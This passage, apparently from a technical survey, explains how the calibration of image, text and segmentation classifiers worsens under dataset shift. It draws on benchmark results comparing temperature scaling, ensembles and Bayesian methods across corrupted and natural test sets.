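| Older camera | 28.6% |
| Photographs from 2018 | 28.3% |
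| Photographs from 2017 | 27.7% |
| Photographs from France | 56.7% |

Changing the camera or the year hardly affected the error, while changing the country doubled it. A test set that changed all three at once could not have separated their effects.

### Why ImageNet-A is a biased test for ResNets

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs that people can usually classify. Its creators estimate human accuracy at about 90%. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, selected the images as follows:

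1. They downloaded labelled photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr and other websites.
2. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers deleted the photograph if any crop received the right answer, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as a lynx classified as a Persian cat.
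4. They checked the remaining images by hand.

For dragonflies, 81,413 photographs shrank to 8,925 after the second step and 1,452 after the third, and the researchers picked 80 of those.

Selecting test images because a classifier got them wrong makes that classifier look overconfident, even if it is well calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier labels 1,000 images with confidence 0.8 and gets 200 wrong. On those 200 alone, its accuracy is zero, so the selection by itself produces a signed gap of 0.8 between confidence and accuracy.

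Much of this bias also affects networks similar to the two used for filtering. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified only 2.2% of ImageNet-A correctly, and a ResNet-152 only 6.1%. DeiT-base, which has a different design called a vision transformer, reached 28.2%. Some of its advantage may be real, but we can't tell how much from ImageNet-A, because its images were chosen to be ones that ResNets get wrong.

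Taori and colleagues found the same bias across a large collection of models. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet performed close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is useful for finding mistakes that models share, but it is poorly suited to comparing the calibration of ResNets with that of other networks.

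### Do corruption results predict natural shifts?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They did not simply compare accuracy on shifted data, because a model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on shifted ones too. They used 78 standard models to fit a curve β that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

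ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

For the models with special training or extra data, they then calculated the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness to natural shifts.

| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
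| ObjectNet | About 0 |
| ImageNet-A | About 0 |

A model's robustness to corruptions therefore reveals little about its robustness to most of these natural shifts. The higher values for video frames might be due to motion blur and compression, but Taori and colleagues do not establish the cause.

The benefits of data augmentation can vary widely between test sets. Training a ResNet-50 with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, raised its average accuracy on corruptions from 41.6% to 58.3%, but raised its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only 0.7 points. On ImageNet-R, the same combination reduced error from 63.9% to 53.2%.

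The way images are stored also affects the correlations. ImageNet-C stores its images as JPEG files, so every corrupted image is also slightly compressed. Taori and colleagues compared these files with versions they created in memory. The correlation between robustness to brightness changes and robustness on ObjectNet was 0.48 with the stored files, but only 0.11 with the in-memory versions.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues defend corruption benchmarks as a guide to performance on real data. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these, which they call a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. But their data also show limits, since augmentation hardly helped with the French shopfronts, or with clothing photographs that differed in size, viewpoint or zoom.

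These findings are compatible. Corruption tests seem informative about natural changes in texture and image quality, but much less informative about changes in what the images show. ImageNetV2 may be a special case. If its images are mostly harder examples of a familiar kind, methods that target blur or unusual textures would not help much.

Results on clean data do not reliably predict results on corruptions. Nakai and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested whether measurements on the source data, including ECE, could predict which ones would lose the most accuracy. Measurements that predicted this loss on clean test images did not reliably predict it on corrupted ones.

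### What carries over for calibration

Taori and colleagues studied accuracy, but calibration also depends on whether confidence falls when accuracy does. Two shifts that reduce accuracy by the same amount can therefore affect calibration very differently.

Until recently, most studies of calibration under shift used only corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for their eight natural shifts, and some conclusions from the corruption studies held up. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, had done well on corruptions in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, and they also improved calibration on natural shifts. Adding unrelated outlier images to the calibration set helped too, as it had for a method with leading results on the corruption benchmarks CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

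Comparisons between calibrators carried over less reliably from corruptions to natural shifts. Several calibrators designed for shifted data had beaten simpler ones on corruptions but were not always significantly better on natural shifts. A corruption benchmark can therefore help identify promising approaches, but it should not be used to choose between two calibrators for natural data.

### A test procedure

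1. **List the changes expected in use.** For a medical classifier, these might be a new scanner, a different patient population and more blurred scans.
2. **Run a graded corruption test.** Choose corruptions that could plausibly occur, and leave out any that the training or calibration data already contain. Use the same images at all five severities, and plot accuracy, the signed gap and ECE separately for each type. This shows the trend, but the severity at which calibration fails says nothing about how often such images will occur.
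3. **Add at least two natural shifts like those expected.** The medical developer could use one dataset from another scanner and one from another hospital. Ideally, the two should have different confounding factors. If calibration worsens on both, a change in class frequencies that affects only one of them cannot be the whole explanation.
4. **Make the source results comparable.** Use the same class list and the same number of examples for source and target data. Check whether pretraining included images like those in the target set, and reweight the classes if their frequencies differ.
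5. **Report every dataset before calculating an average.** In the StreetView example, the average error over the four shifted test sets is 35.3%. No individual test set has an error close to that figure, and the average hides the fact that only the change of country did serious damage.

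## How much calibration worsens as shift grows

A plain image classifier's ECE can rise from under 5% on clean images to more than 20% on heavily corrupted ones. A milder change, such as moving a wildlife camera, may add only a few points. Temperature scaling usually lowers ECE, but it helps less as the shift gets stronger. Ensembles have stayed better calibrated in most image tests, though not on every kind of data.

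### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether confidences that are reliable on source data stay reliable under shift. They compared seven methods.

| Method | How it produces a confidence |
|---|---|
| Plain network | Takes the highest softmax probability |
| Temperature scaling | Divides the logits by a temperature fitted on source data |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network, predicts many times and averages the results |
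| Ensemble | Averages the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights |
| Stochastic variational inference (SVI) | Learns a probability distribution for each weight and averages predictions over random draws |
| Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI | Apply the same ideas to the end of the network only |

They then tested these methods on five main datasets.

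| Data | Network | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet | Rotated or sideways-shifted digits |
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer ResNet | 16 types of corruption at 5 severities |
| ImageNet | 50-layer ResNet | The same 16 types and 5 severities |
| 20 Newsgroups, online posts | LSTM, a network that reads text word by word | Posts from ten newsgroups left out of training |
| Criteo, online advertising | Network with three hidden layers | Randomly replaced category tokens |

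The Criteo task is to predict whether a user will click on an advert. Each of its 37 million examples has 13 numbers and 26 categories, and each category is stored as a token. Ovadia and colleagues gave each token a set probability of being replaced by a random one, and raised that probability to strengthen the shift. This roughly imitates a website whose categories appear and disappear over time.

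The "shifted" newsgroup posts belong to none of the classifier's classes, so this test can only show whether confidence falls. Ovadia and colleagues report no expected calibration error (ECE) for it.

### How much ECE rose

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each method has 80 ECE values, one for each combination of corruption type and severity. Ovadia and colleagues summarize them by their quartiles. For example, the plain network's ECE was below 0.127 on half of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets and above 0.288 on a quarter of them.

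| Data | Quartile of ECE | Plain | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| | Upper | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Lower | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| | Upper | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | Lower | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
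| | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| | Upper | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

The quartiles mix all corruption types and severities, so the median is not the result at severity 3, and two methods' upper quartiles may come from different corruptions. Plots by severity in the same study show that ECE rises with severity on both image datasets. Sampling noise cannot explain the increase, because a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of only about 0.01 on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

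On images, temperature scaling still beat no recalibration, but its advantage shrank as shift grew. On ImageNet, it lowered the lower quartile of expected calibration error by 46%, the median by 29% and the upper quartile by 21%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the median by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%, to 0.180. A developer who has only source data should therefore still fit a temperature, but should not expect the calibration measured on that data to hold under shift.

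On Criteo, temperature scaling worsened results at all three quartiles and also raised the median negative log-likelihood from 0.788 to 0.829. Ovadia and colleagues do not explain why. The network may have been slightly underconfident on source data. The fitted temperature would then have been below 1, raising confidences that became too high under the shift.

The ensemble had the lowest upper-quartile ECE on both image datasets, but temperature scaling and dropout had lower ECE under mild CIFAR-10 corruption. On Criteo, the ensemble's ECE was about the same as the plain network's, but its median Brier score was better, at 0.366 against 0.385. About 25% of the Criteo examples are clicks, and a constant forecast of 25% would have a Brier score of about 0.375. At the median level of shift, the plain network's probabilities were therefore slightly worse than this constant forecast, and the ensemble's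 were slightly better.

On ImageNet, dropout lowered the median ECE from the plain network's 0.102 to 0.043 but raised the median Brier score from 0.733 to 0.754. Its confidences matched its accuracy better, even though its predictions were less informative overall.

### Why averaging networks helps

Networks that start from different random weights learn to agree on images like those in the training data, because training pushes them all towards the same labels. Nothing pushes them to agree on unfamiliar images. Suppose each of five networks has a confidence of 0.9. On a clear photograph all five answer "cat", and the average probability of "cat" is 0.9. On a blurred one, three answer "cat" and two answer "dog", and each gives the remaining 0.1 to the other animal. The average probability of "cat" is then

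(3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.58

The ensemble still predicts "cat", but with much lower confidence. An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the most likely class. Averaging also tends to raise accuracy, and both effects reduce overconfidence.

An ensemble corrects overconfidence only on images where its networks disagree. If all five networks make the same mistake with confidence 0.9, the ensemble also makes it with confidence 0.9.

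Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks. For M networks trained in the same way, the expected Brier score is

B(M) = B(∞) + V/M

where B(∞) is the score of an infinitely large ensemble and V measures how much the members' probabilities vary around their average. Five networks therefore achieve 80% of the possible improvement over one network, ten achieve 90%, and fifty achieve 98%. This matches what Ovadia and colleagues measured under increasing blur. Ensembles of up to 50 networks kept improving, but most of the gain came with five. The formula does not hold exactly for ECE, but it explains why many later studies use five members. Cost is the other reason, since five networks take five times as much computation and storage as one.

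An ensemble's advantage could also come from having more weights than a single network. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer of their plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated. The comparison is not exact, because doubling the filters gives about four times as many weights and the ensemble had ten times as many, but the lack of any gain makes size an unlikely explanation. A wider network gives only one prediction, so its confidence is not lowered by disagreement between members, as an ensemble's is.

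### Rankings that did not carry over

SVI was the least accurate method on ordinary MNIST digits, but under strong shift it had by far the best Brier score. It was less confident than the other methods and made fewer confident mistakes. This advantage did not carry over to the other datasets. On CIFAR-10 its median ECE was 0.064, higher than for temperature scaling, dropout and the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet, and on Criteo its ECE was 0.254 at every quartile.

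The last-layer methods take less compute because most of the network runs only once, but they did little to improve calibration under shift. On CIFAR-10, their median ECEs were 0.136 and 0.135, slightly worse than the plain network's 0.127. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout matched temperature scaling at about 0.07, and last-layer SVI did no better than the plain network.

On the newsgroup posts, only the ensemble consistently spread its probabilities more widely over the classes when the posts came from unfamiliar groups. Temperature scaling made little difference. A further test used DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria mixed with sequences from 60 unknown ones. The ensemble did best again, but it was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with a confidence of at least 0.9.

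### Bayesian networks and the starting point

Dropout and SVI are approximate Bayesian methods. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many sets of weights that fit the training data, which should lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs for the same reason that an ensemble's falls. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested newer methods of this kind and also combined them with ensembles.

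The table gives the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) on CIFAR-10 for clean images and for corruption severities 1, 3 and 5, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. Bayes by Backprop is a form of stochastic variational inference (SVI). SWAG records the network's weights as they change late in training, then draws new sets of weights that resemble them.

| Method | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Accuracy, clean to severity 5 |
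|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | +0.045 | +0.080 | +0.128 | +0.217 | 92.5% to 68.9% |
| Ensemble of plain networks | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.027 | +0.075 | 94.4% to 73.3% |
| Bayes by Backprop | +0.046 | +0.083 | +0.154 | +0.268 | 89.8% to 58.4% |
| SWAG | −0.042 | −0.047 | −0.031 | +0.012 | 92.1% to 69.6% |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | −0.099 | −0.117 | −0.117 | −0.082 | 94.0% to 72.8% |

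Confidence fell less than accuracy in both models. Between clean images and corruption severity 5, the plain network's accuracy fell by 24 points and its confidence by 6, while the ensemble's accuracy fell by 21 points and its confidence by 13.

Contrary to the usual pattern, SWAG was better calibrated at severity 5 (ECE 0.018) than on clean images (ECE 0.042). It was underconfident on clean images, and its accuracy then fell somewhat faster than its confidence, which narrowed the gap between them. ECE therefore rises steadily with severity only for models that start out overconfident or close to calibrated, which excludes some newer image models.

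Ensembles lower confidence even when it is already too low. SWAG was underconfident on clean images, and an ensemble of SWAG networks was even more underconfident, with an ECE of 0.099. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles are usually less confident than single models, but not automatically better calibrated. Before building an ensemble, it is therefore worth checking the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, which shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

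A Bayesian method is no guarantee either. Bayes by Backprop ended up more overconfident than the plain network, and much less accurate.

### Natural shifts

Seligmann and colleagues also tested these methods on natural shifts from WILDS. In iWildCam, the test photographs show wildlife in new places. In RxRx1, a classifier identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, and the test images come from new laboratory batches. In FMoW, a classifier identifies buildings and land use in satellite images, and the test images come from different years than the training images.

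| Dataset | Plain network, source ECE | Plain network, target ECE | Ensemble, target ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.019 |
| RxRx1 | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.071 |
| FMoW, all regions | – | 0.353 | 0.128 |
| FMoW, least accurate region | – | 0.526 | 0.271 |

The shift added only 0.036 to the plain network's ECE on iWildCam and 0.030 on RxRx1. Most of the miscalibration was already there on source data. The poor results relative to CIFAR-10 reflect hard tasks and overconfident networks more than sensitivity to shift. For iWildCam, measuring ECE on source data would have given a developer a fair idea of the ECE at the new locations.

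The ensemble reduced calibration error on all three datasets, but the remaining error varied widely. On iWildCam, the ensemble was nearly calibrated. In FMoW's least accurate region, it was right 34% of the time with an average confidence of about 61%. ECE over all FMoW regions was less than half that region's ECE, so the overall figure understates how overconfident the ensemble was there.

A method can achieve low ECE and still be almost useless, like the constant rain forecast. On RxRx1, one version of Bayes by Backprop had a target ECE of 0.015, against 0.262 for the plain network, but it classified only 3.5% of the images correctly, compared with 8.3% for the plain network.

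For text, Seligmann and colleagues adapted DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to detect toxic comments and to predict star ratings from product reviews by new reviewers. Ensembles brought almost no benefit in accuracy or calibration on either task. The researchers suspect that all members started from the same pretrained weights and ended up with nearly the same solution, which would leave little disagreement to average. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights and still improved a great deal. The failure may be specific to DistilBERT. For pretrained models in general, it is worth measuring how often ensemble members disagree on target data before training several of them.

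### Semantic segmentation

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as "road", "car" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested models trained on Cityscapes under two natural shifts, using the IDD and ACDC datasets. Cityscapes shows European cities by day in mostly good weather, IDD shows streets in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and ACDC shows driving in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

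The standard accuracy measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the correct labels overlap by the total area that either covers, and averages the results over the classes. The table gives mIoU and ECE in percent for four of the models.

| Model | mIoU: Cityscapes | mIoU: IDD | mIoU: ACDC | ECE: Cityscapes | ECE: IDD | ECE: ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
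| ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 57.2 | 46.7 | 0.65 | 5.20 | 19.63 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 0.81 | 5.27 | 20.07 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 0.83 | 4.14 | 18.59 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 1.93 | 6.46 | 21.37 |

Segmenter was no more accurate than ResNet-50, the oldest design, on Cityscapes, but it was more than 16 points more accurate on ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in adverse conditions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on ACDC was only one point lower. Newer designs were much more accurate in bad weather but about as overconfident. De Jorge and colleagues found no family of models that was better calibrated than the others in all conditions.

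The reported increase from Cityscapes to ACDC is about 40-fold for calibration error and two- to three-fold for mIoU error. However, the 40-fold figure compares every model with the best-calibrated model on Cityscapes, whose ECE was close to zero. Relative to its own ECE on Cityscapes, each model in the table had an increase of between 11- and 30-fold. SegFormer had the smallest relative increase only because it was the worst calibrated on Cityscapes. The absolute increase is a better guide, and it was between 17 and 20 percentage points for all four models.

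Temperatures fitted on Cityscapes improved calibration overall, but the relative gains on IDD and ACDC were marginal. Mask2Former, which produces a different kind of output from the other models, was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes, but its calibration worsened less as the shift grew.

Ensembles seem to help less in segmentation than in image classification. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues trained five networks for each of three tasks in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026). Without shift, averaging the networks' probabilities lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.044 on Cityscapes and from 0.017 to 0.015 on aerial photographs of roads, but ECE stayed at 0.340 on brain tumour scans. On Cityscapes the ensemble was also clearly more accurate, and fitting a temperature to its output reduced ECE further, to 0.011. Kirscher and colleagues report that the trends on unshifted data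 persist on corrupted Cityscapes images.

The way the networks are averaged also affects calibration. When Kirscher and colleagues averaged the logits instead of the probabilities, ECE on Cityscapes was 0.058, hardly better than a single network's.

### Satellite models under cloud, noise and blur

The largest increases come from *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images for use in many tasks. The study compares eight of them with seven networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and one simple baseline with random filters. The researchers kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a final classification layer, the usual way to deploy such models. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images from four classification datasets.

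The table shows average ECE for the two pretrained groups.

| Corruption | Pretrained on | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Satellite images | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| | Photographs | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise | Satellite images | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| | Photographs | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
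| Motion blur | Satellite images | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| | Photographs | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Accuracy also fell under the corruptions. Averaged over all 16 models, it dropped from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. It was 8%, close to guessing, under the strongest sensor noise, and 47% under motion blur at severity 5. Cloud at severity 5 covers the whole image, so a sensible system would probably reject images at the high end of the table before classifying them. The results at severities 1 and 2 matter more in practice, and ECE there was already between 0.12 and 0.29 for satellite models under cloud.

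ECE stops rising when accuracy is almost zero. ViT-B/16, a network pretrained on photographs, had an ECE of 0.73 at noise severity 4 and 0.53 at severity 5. When nearly every answer is wrong, ECE is close to the average confidence, so the drop mostly reflects lower confidence.

The two groups had almost the same accuracy and ECE on clean images, but the satellite models became more overconfident under every corruption at every severity. One possible cause is that corruption changes their internal representation of an image too little to lower the final layer's confidence. On a similarity scale where 1 means that corruption left the arrangement of the images unchanged, satellite models averaged about 0.82 and the others 0.61.

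The evidence for this is only a correlation, and one satellite model, Panopticon, had a stable representation but few confident errors. The two groups also differ in design and size. Training on photographs often includes artificial blur and colour changes, which could have prepared the networks trained on them for some of the corruptions.

Results on clean images were a poor guide to choosing a model for shifted images. The study compares rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The τ between the models' rankings by ECE on clean images and by ECE at cloud severity 3 was 0.07. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all 16 models on clean images, 0.064, but the lowest at cloud severity 3, 0.09. With only 16 models, the exact value of τ is uncertain, but the agreement between rankings weakened as severity increased under all three corruptions.

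The researchers tried three repairs, and none of them restored calibration:

- **Temperature scaling.** They fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset. At cloud severity 3, this left the satellite models' average ECE almost unchanged, but individual models moved in both directions. ECE fell by 0.066 for the satellite model Prithvi but rose by 0.069 for Swin-Tiny, which lost much of its advantage.
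- **Ensembles.** They trained five final layers for each model and averaged the predictions. This helped some models considerably. At cloud severity 5 it lowered ECE by 0.182 for OLMo-Base and by 0.153 for Clay, but raised it by 0.027 for Prithvi. All five layers received the same features from the same fixed network, which probably left them less room to disagree than five separately trained networks would have had.
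- **A Gaussian process.** They replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model that averages over many possible functions. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. That trade pays off only if heavily clouded images are common.

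## How the pattern differs in newer and larger models

Most networks in the 2019 benchmark were fairly small and were trained on a single dataset. Newer image classifiers are larger and usually pretrained on millions of other images. Some lose calibration more slowly as a shift grows. A few have a lower ECE on corrupted images than on clean ones, because they start out underconfident and the shift pushes them towards overconfidence.

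### Model families compared in 2021

Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Their main comparison covers seven of these.

| Family | Design | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Vision transformer | Large labelled datasets |
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers | Large labelled datasets |
| BiT | ResNet (convolutional) | Labelled datasets of three sizes |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Social media images with hashtags as labels |
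| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels |
| CLIP | Separate image and text networks | Images with captions |
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | ImageNet |

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers cut the image into patches and can combine distant patches starting in the first layer. Every model except CLIP received its final training on ImageNet.

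The researchers fitted a temperature for each model on a random 20% of ImageNet's validation images and tested on the other 80%. They removed the corrupted copies of the fitting images from ImageNet-C, then used the same temperatures on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. They computed ECE with 100 equal-mass bins.

On clean images, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were accurate and well calibrated compared with older networks. Within most families, the larger models had slightly higher ECE, as Guo and colleagues had found in 2017, but they were also more accurate.

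On ImageNet-C, ECE generally rose with corruption severity in every family, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the convolutional families, both before and after temperature scaling. The effect of size reversed under strong corruption, where the larger models in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones, especially after temperature scaling. For some recent families, calibration worsened so slowly that Minderer and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy the bigger practical problem.

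On the three natural datasets, more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated, but the evidence from ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A is weaker than that from ImageNet-R. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so each of the 100 bins holds only 100 images. Chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, and more if it were less accurate. The temperature-scaled models had ECEs of about 0.05 to 0.07 on this dataset, so noise could explain part of the differences. ImageNet-A puts BiT and SimCLR at a disadvantage because both are built on ResNets, and its creators selected images that ResNets misclassify. The differences on ImageNet-R are too large for noise to explain, and the Brier score and log-likelihood ranked the families similarly after adjusting for accuracy.

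The amount of pretraining data did not explain why some model families were better calibrated on clean images. The researchers compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the expected calibration error of the smallest version barely changed with more data (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185), and that of a larger version showed no steady trend (0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236). The researchers suspect that architecture matters more, but the families also differ in how they were trained.

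### Does good calibration on source data predict good calibration under shift?

Ovadia and colleagues concluded in 2019 that better calibration on source data does not usually mean better calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues found the opposite for model families. The models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on the natural shifts they tested.

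Ovadia and colleagues mostly kept the architecture fixed and changed the method that produced the confidences. Temperature scaling, for example, can remove nearly all of a network's miscalibration on source data without changing which shifted images it gets wrong. Minderer and colleagues instead compared networks that had learned different features and differed widely in accuracy. If a network loses less accuracy under shift, its confidence needs to fall less to stay calibrated, which may be why the more accurate networks tended to be better calibrated.

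A developer choosing between calibrators for one network should therefore not rely on their source ECE. Source results are more informative for choosing between networks, but they are not always reliable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, source ECE did not predict how the models would rank under cloud, perhaps because their ECEs on clean images were very similar.

### Models that start underconfident

Hekler and colleagues found an even clearer exception in 2025. They tested three established models (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a Swin Transformer) and three newer ones:

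- ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers
- BEiT-B/16, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images
- EVA-S/14, a transformer with similar pretraining

They fitted calibrators on 10% of ImageNet's validation images and tested on the rest, on 19 types of corruption at five severities, and on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A.

On clean images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the vision transformer. ConvNeXt's calibration error was mostly underconfidence, so its average confidence was about 77%.

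As corruption became more severe, ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones, even though all six lost accuracy. On ImageNetV2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, it rose sharply for the older models but changed little for the newer ones.

### Why calibration error can fall under shift

The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, explains both patterns. Under shift, accuracy usually falls more than confidence, so the gap rises. An overconfident model's gap therefore moves further from zero, while an underconfident model's gap moves towards zero and then past it.

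The table shows the size of the gap for three hypothetical models as a shift pushes it upward by the same amount in each.

| Upward push | Starts at +0.04 | Starts at 0 | Starts at −0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

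The underconfident model is best calibrated when dataset shift has moved it 0.09 toward overconfidence. At 0.18, it is as badly calibrated as it was at the start, but it is now overconfident, which is more dangerous. Expected calibration error (ECE) also falls and then rises, but it may not reach zero at its lowest point.

The ImageNetV2 results fit this account. If each model's errors mostly have the same sign, the changes in ECE show how far the signed gap moved. It rose by about 0.02 to 0.04 for the newer models and 0.02 to 0.05 for the older ones. These increases are similar, so whether ECE fell or rose depended on the signed gap before the shift.

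The newer models differ both in their calibration before shift and in how much it changes under shift. Hekler and colleagues found that these models moved less towards overconfidence across the synthetic and natural shifts. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts.

The gap can also fall. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of SWAG networks became slightly more underconfident under mild corruption before the trend reversed. A developer can use the signed gap on source data to predict the likely direction of change in ECE, but needs labelled target data to measure the size of the change.

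### What makes a model underconfident

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization (training techniques that discourage overfitting) as possible causes of the newer models' underconfidence, but they do not establish the cause.

Label smoothing, a common regularization technique, lowers confidence directly. It replaces the training target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number and spreads the remainder over all the classes. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target for the correct class is about 0.90. A network that matched these targets exactly would have a confidence of about 0.90 even on images it always classified correctly.

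Roschewitz and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training can produce this pattern. They trained the same architectures with different losses and tested them on eight natural shifts. One version combined label smoothing with entropy regularization, which rewards a network for spreading its probabilities more widely. Without later recalibration, this version had the lowest target ECE on seven of the eight datasets, and on Living17 and Entity30 its ECE was half that of a network trained with the standard loss.

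The combination also gave the best calibration under shift on six of the eight datasets for models that started from pretrained networks, but it often worsened calibration on source data. This trade-off is expected if the training makes the models underconfident and the shift later cancels that underconfidence.

### Temperature scaling on the newer models

On clean images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the vision transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. Correcting the average confidence therefore removes much of the apparent conflict with the 2021 results.

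Temperature scaling helped less under shift and sometimes made calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues found that it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. It also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNetV2. ConvNeXt still benefited greatly on ImageNetV2 but not on ImageNet-A. Temperature scaling corrects underconfidence on clean images that would otherwise have offset the effect of the shift.

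After recalibration, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shifts. Temperature scaling may therefore be the wrong choice for EVA on heavily corrupted images, but that does not necessarily make EVA a worse choice than ResNet-50.

More flexible calibrators did not solve the problem of calibration degrading under shift. Isotonic regression and spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve to the confidences, worked best on clean ImageNet images. Their advantage over temperature scaling narrowed as corruption grew, and temperature scaling did better for the vision transformer at severity 5.

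### The usual pattern returns after fine-tuning

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) four of the pretrained networks on four medical datasets, which contained breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Minderer and colleagues' suspicion about architecture would suggest the opposite.

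The researchers also applied 15 types of corruption to the skin images, including black corners, stray characters, noise and blur. ECE now rose with classification error for all four architectures, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE under corruption, while BEiT's rose the least.

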